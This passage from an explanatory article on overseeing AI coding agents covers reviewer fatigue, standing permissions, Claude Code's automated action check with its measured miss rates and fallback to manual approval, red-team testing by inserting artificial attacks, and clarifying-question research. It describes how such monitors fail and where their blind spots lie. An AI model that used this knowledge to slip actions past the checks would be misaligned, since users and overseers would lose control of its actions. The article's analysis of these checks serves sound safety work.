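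| Reviews before she tires | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions that run at that share | Dangerous actions that run if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The number of reviews before the simulated reviewer tires, the 2-point decline, the 20% floor and the perfect start are assumptions. Turan says that the peak in safety follows from these assumptions and is not a finding about people. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, which is already below the model's floor. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, whereas a half-hour break restored the accuracy of people watching Mackworth's clock.

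The safest shares of actions to review don't carry over to ordinary work, because 64% of this list is 80 reviews, but 64% of a 1,000-action session would be 640. The order of the list probably matters too. By Turan's formula, if the dangerous actions had come at regular intervals, a reviewer who tires after 25 reviews and reviewed everything would have let through about 51% of them instead of 57%.

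Turan also had a language model play three reviewers to test whether they would agree on which actions are risky. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the "cautious" one called 45 safe. Real people might agree more or less, but a designer who adjusts a guard to one person's labels also adopts that person's tolerance for risk.

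### Plans, standing permissions and automated checks

If a reviewer can handle only a limited number of requests, an agent's designer has to decide which to drop. One option is to have the reviewer look over a whole plan before the agent starts, which could replace 40 prompts with one decision. Claude Code users also reject plans far more often than single commands.

But an agent can still make mistakes when carrying out a sound plan. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace the origin of the first fatal error in each of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The error arose during task setup in 13 runs, and while an agent was choosing or revising a plan or an action in 24. Even a perfect reviewer of plans could therefore have caught at most 37 of the 95 errors, and probably fewer, because some of those choices came after the work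 had begun.

A *standing permission* lets the person decide once for all later actions of the same type. This works best for actions that are harmless or easy to undo. Claude Code always allows tools that only read or search files. In its automatic mode, it also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, because the user can inspect and reverse the changes later.

A standing permission works badly when the same command can be safe or dangerous depending on the context. A rule that allows all uploads, for example, permits routine uploads of code to a team's private store but also uploads to a public one, which can leak company secrets. Broad rules also allow actions the user didn't foresee, so the automatic mode suspends any rule that would let the agent run arbitrary code.

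An automated check evaluates each action in context without requiring the person's attention. In Claude Code, it reviews actions that the standing permissions don't cover, such as shell commands and changes outside the project. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't affect its decision.

The check first runs a quick, cautious filter that blocks or allows each action, then a slower stage that reconsiders only what the filter blocked. In Anthropic's tests, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Adding the second stage reduced needless blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The 17% figure comes from such a small test that the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

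### When Claude Code returns to manual approval

When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. The agent may find one or ask the user for permission. A needless block therefore usually requires one more attempt by the agent and none of the user's time.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. If the agent is running with no one to ask, the program stops it instead.

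At the measured rate of 0.4%, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions to accumulate twenty needless blocks, and the chance that three particular harmless actions in a row would all be blocked is about one in 16 million. A session that reaches either limit therefore probably has a real problem. These figures assume that the errors are independent, but an agent that is needlessly blocked may try something similar next, and the check may wrongly block that too.

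The rule uses the check's own decisions to determine when a session needs a person's attention. But that person may have been doing something else for an hour, and must then approve individual commands in a session that has gone wrong and that they haven't followed. This is the out-of-the-loop problem again. Anthropic's two posts on the automatic mode don't report how often sessions reach the limits or how well users decide afterwards.

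### What about the errors nobody sees?

The fallback rule counts only the actions the check blocks. If the check wrongly allows an action, the count doesn't rise and no prompt appears, so the user may not find out until something breaks. Manual approval at least shows someone the command. A user who trusts the check may also stop looking at the agent's work, as people did when a steady program monitored their gauges.

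Anthropic replies that people who click through prompts miss far more, as its experiment with paid testers suggests. Someone who approves a dangerous command by mistake also doesn't know she has done so. The reply is weaker for a user who reads every request carefully, and Anthropic concedes that the check is arguably a step backwards for her.

Even if the check misses less than people do, a single blind spot can affect all its users at once, because the same check runs in every session, whereas different people overlook different things. But a single correction to the check also reaches every user.

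Developers can look for blind spots by testing the check with actions they know to be dangerous. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's check by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic improved the check, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one caught. Such tests estimate how often the check fails, but they don't identify which of a user's past actions it should have stopped.

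### Which clarifying question is worth asking?

An automated check can replace many approvals, but it can't determine which task the user meant. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues had language models use the basic rule to calculate whether a clarifying question was worth asking, with a fixed penalty per question. The model itself lists what the user might want, assigns each possibility a probability, and revises those probabilities for each possible answer it generates.

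They tested the calculation on guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, choosing a flight and shopping from a vague request. They compared it with rules such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the model's confidence was high enough. The calculation did at least as well as the best version of these rules in 18 of 20 settings. It also took the stakes into account, so in a diagnosis worth ten points, the model kept asking for several rounds after it would have stopped under a confidence rule.

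In a test that combined the animals and the diseases, the method beat the best alternative when the penalty for each question was small, but not when it was larger. It scored 5.01 against 3.65 at a penalty of 0.05, and 1.38 against 2.28 at 0.10. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, worse than never asking. The model's probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals, so it may have overestimated the value of the answers. Dong and colleagues also chose these penalties themselves instead of measuring how much effort a question takes.

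Some methods choose the question that reduces uncertainty the most. According to *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), a value-of-information calculation amounts to this if it ignores the task's reward and the costs. Suppose an agent doesn't know which of eight colours the user wants for a chart, and also doesn't know whether to delete a test database or the live one. If all the options are equally likely, the colour question removes three bits of uncertainty and the database question only one. An agent that considers only uncertainty would ask about the colour first.

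Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, measure a question's value by how much it raises the chance of choosing the right action. Their agents use software tools that need specific details, such as a time or a file name. Take an agent that has to book a meeting (the figures are invented):

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 40% | 20% |
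| 14:00 | 30% | 10% |

If the agent books now, its best choice is room A at 10:00, which has a 40% chance of being right. If it asks about the time, it can book room A at whichever time the user names, with a 40% + 30% = 70% chance of being right. If it asks about the room, the chance is 40% + 20% = 60%, so asking about the time is more useful.

In a test of the method, a language model played users who made vague requests. With GPT-4o as the agent, the method got 59.7% of the tool calls right and asked 1.39 questions per task. The best alternative got 55.7% right with 2.56 questions. But when the request contained everything the agent needed, the method still asked 1.08 questions on average.

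The penalty that Suri and colleagues chose may partly explain this. The agent receives it only when it asks about the same detail again. This penalty cut the number of questions by 18–27% with little effect on success, but it doesn't represent the burden of interrupting someone. The method also treats all wrong actions as equally bad, so a misdirected lunch invitation counts as much as a misdirected contract.

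### When does an answer come too late?

An answer that arrives late may be worth less because the agent has already acted on a guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, describe an agent that spends 30 steps building a report on calendar quarters before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters. They reason that an answer at time $t$ can be worth at most

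$$V(t) \le V(0)\,(1 - C(t)),$$

where $V(0)$ is its value at the start and $C(t)$ is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information.

To measure the loss, they removed one piece of information from each of 84 tasks and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps that a fully informed agent needs. The agents couldn't ask for it. The experiment included more than 6,000 runs across three sets of tasks and four models. The table shows the share of tasks in which an agent succeeded at least once in three tries. "Input" means the data the agent should use.

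| Tasks and missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tool tasks, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Short tool tasks, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Code repair, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Code repair, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

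In the short tasks, learning the goal early was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30% of the way through. An agent should therefore confirm the goal in its first few steps. It can do this when it asks the person to approve its plan, although questions about the data may come up only once it has opened the files.

Gulati and colleagues claim in their abstract that supplying information after the midpoint is worse than supplying none. Their results for code repair contradict this, because agents given information at 90% still succeeded more often than agents given none, whichever kind of information was missing. Agents may be able to revise code more easily than a series of completed actions. The extra message may also have prompted some agents to check their work, which would help regardless of what the message said. Each figure rests on only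 about 20 to 30 combinations of task and model, so differences of a few points mean little. In the third set, which consisted of office tasks, agents rarely succeeded even with full instructions, and the timing of the information had no discernible effect on tasks with an unclear goal.

### Do agents know when they need help?

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions of incomplete office tasks in which three models could ask a simulated user for help. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude 50%. That would have been too late to ask about a missing goal in the short tool tasks, but no best time had emerged for office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked most often but succeeded in only 3% of sessions, compared with 11% for Claude, so asking more often doesn't show that a model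 knows what it needs. All three models have successors, which may behave differently.

Agents also overlook signs that they have gone wrong. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample excludes runs in which an agent noticed a mistake and recovered, so the figures don't show how often agents catch their errors overall. The labels also came from a language model. Still, an agent that doesn't act on evidence of its errors is unlikely to consult a person at the right moment.

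One remedy is to make looking for missing information a separate task for the agent. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the agent score, at each step, how much the request leaves open and how confident it is in its next action. An agent can be sure how to send a message and still not know who should receive it. In *Ask or Assume*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) use a multi-agent system that separates detecting incomplete instructions from writing code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system solved 69.4% of a set of programming problems that lacked important details, significantly more than a standard single agent. Success rates alone can't show whether the improvement was worth the user's time.

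Training can also help. Suri and colleagues trained two small models on examples in which the agent had to ask a question, use a tool, decline or answer directly. They gave a larger reward for using a tool when the details were nearly certain and for asking when they weren't. When the models only had to respond to a request, this raised the smaller one's accuracy from 36.5% to 65.2% and the larger one's from 36.7% to 62.9%. Ordinary rewards for correct choices raised accuracy to only 55.0% and 45.1%.

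The improvement depended heavily on how the models were tested. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities the models gave each option, accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, to roughly 36% for both models. They also reported the best of three training runs, and the test requests came from the same collection as the training examples. The models had learned to respond better to requests of this kind, but the results don't show whether they would recognise missing information while carrying out a long task themselves.
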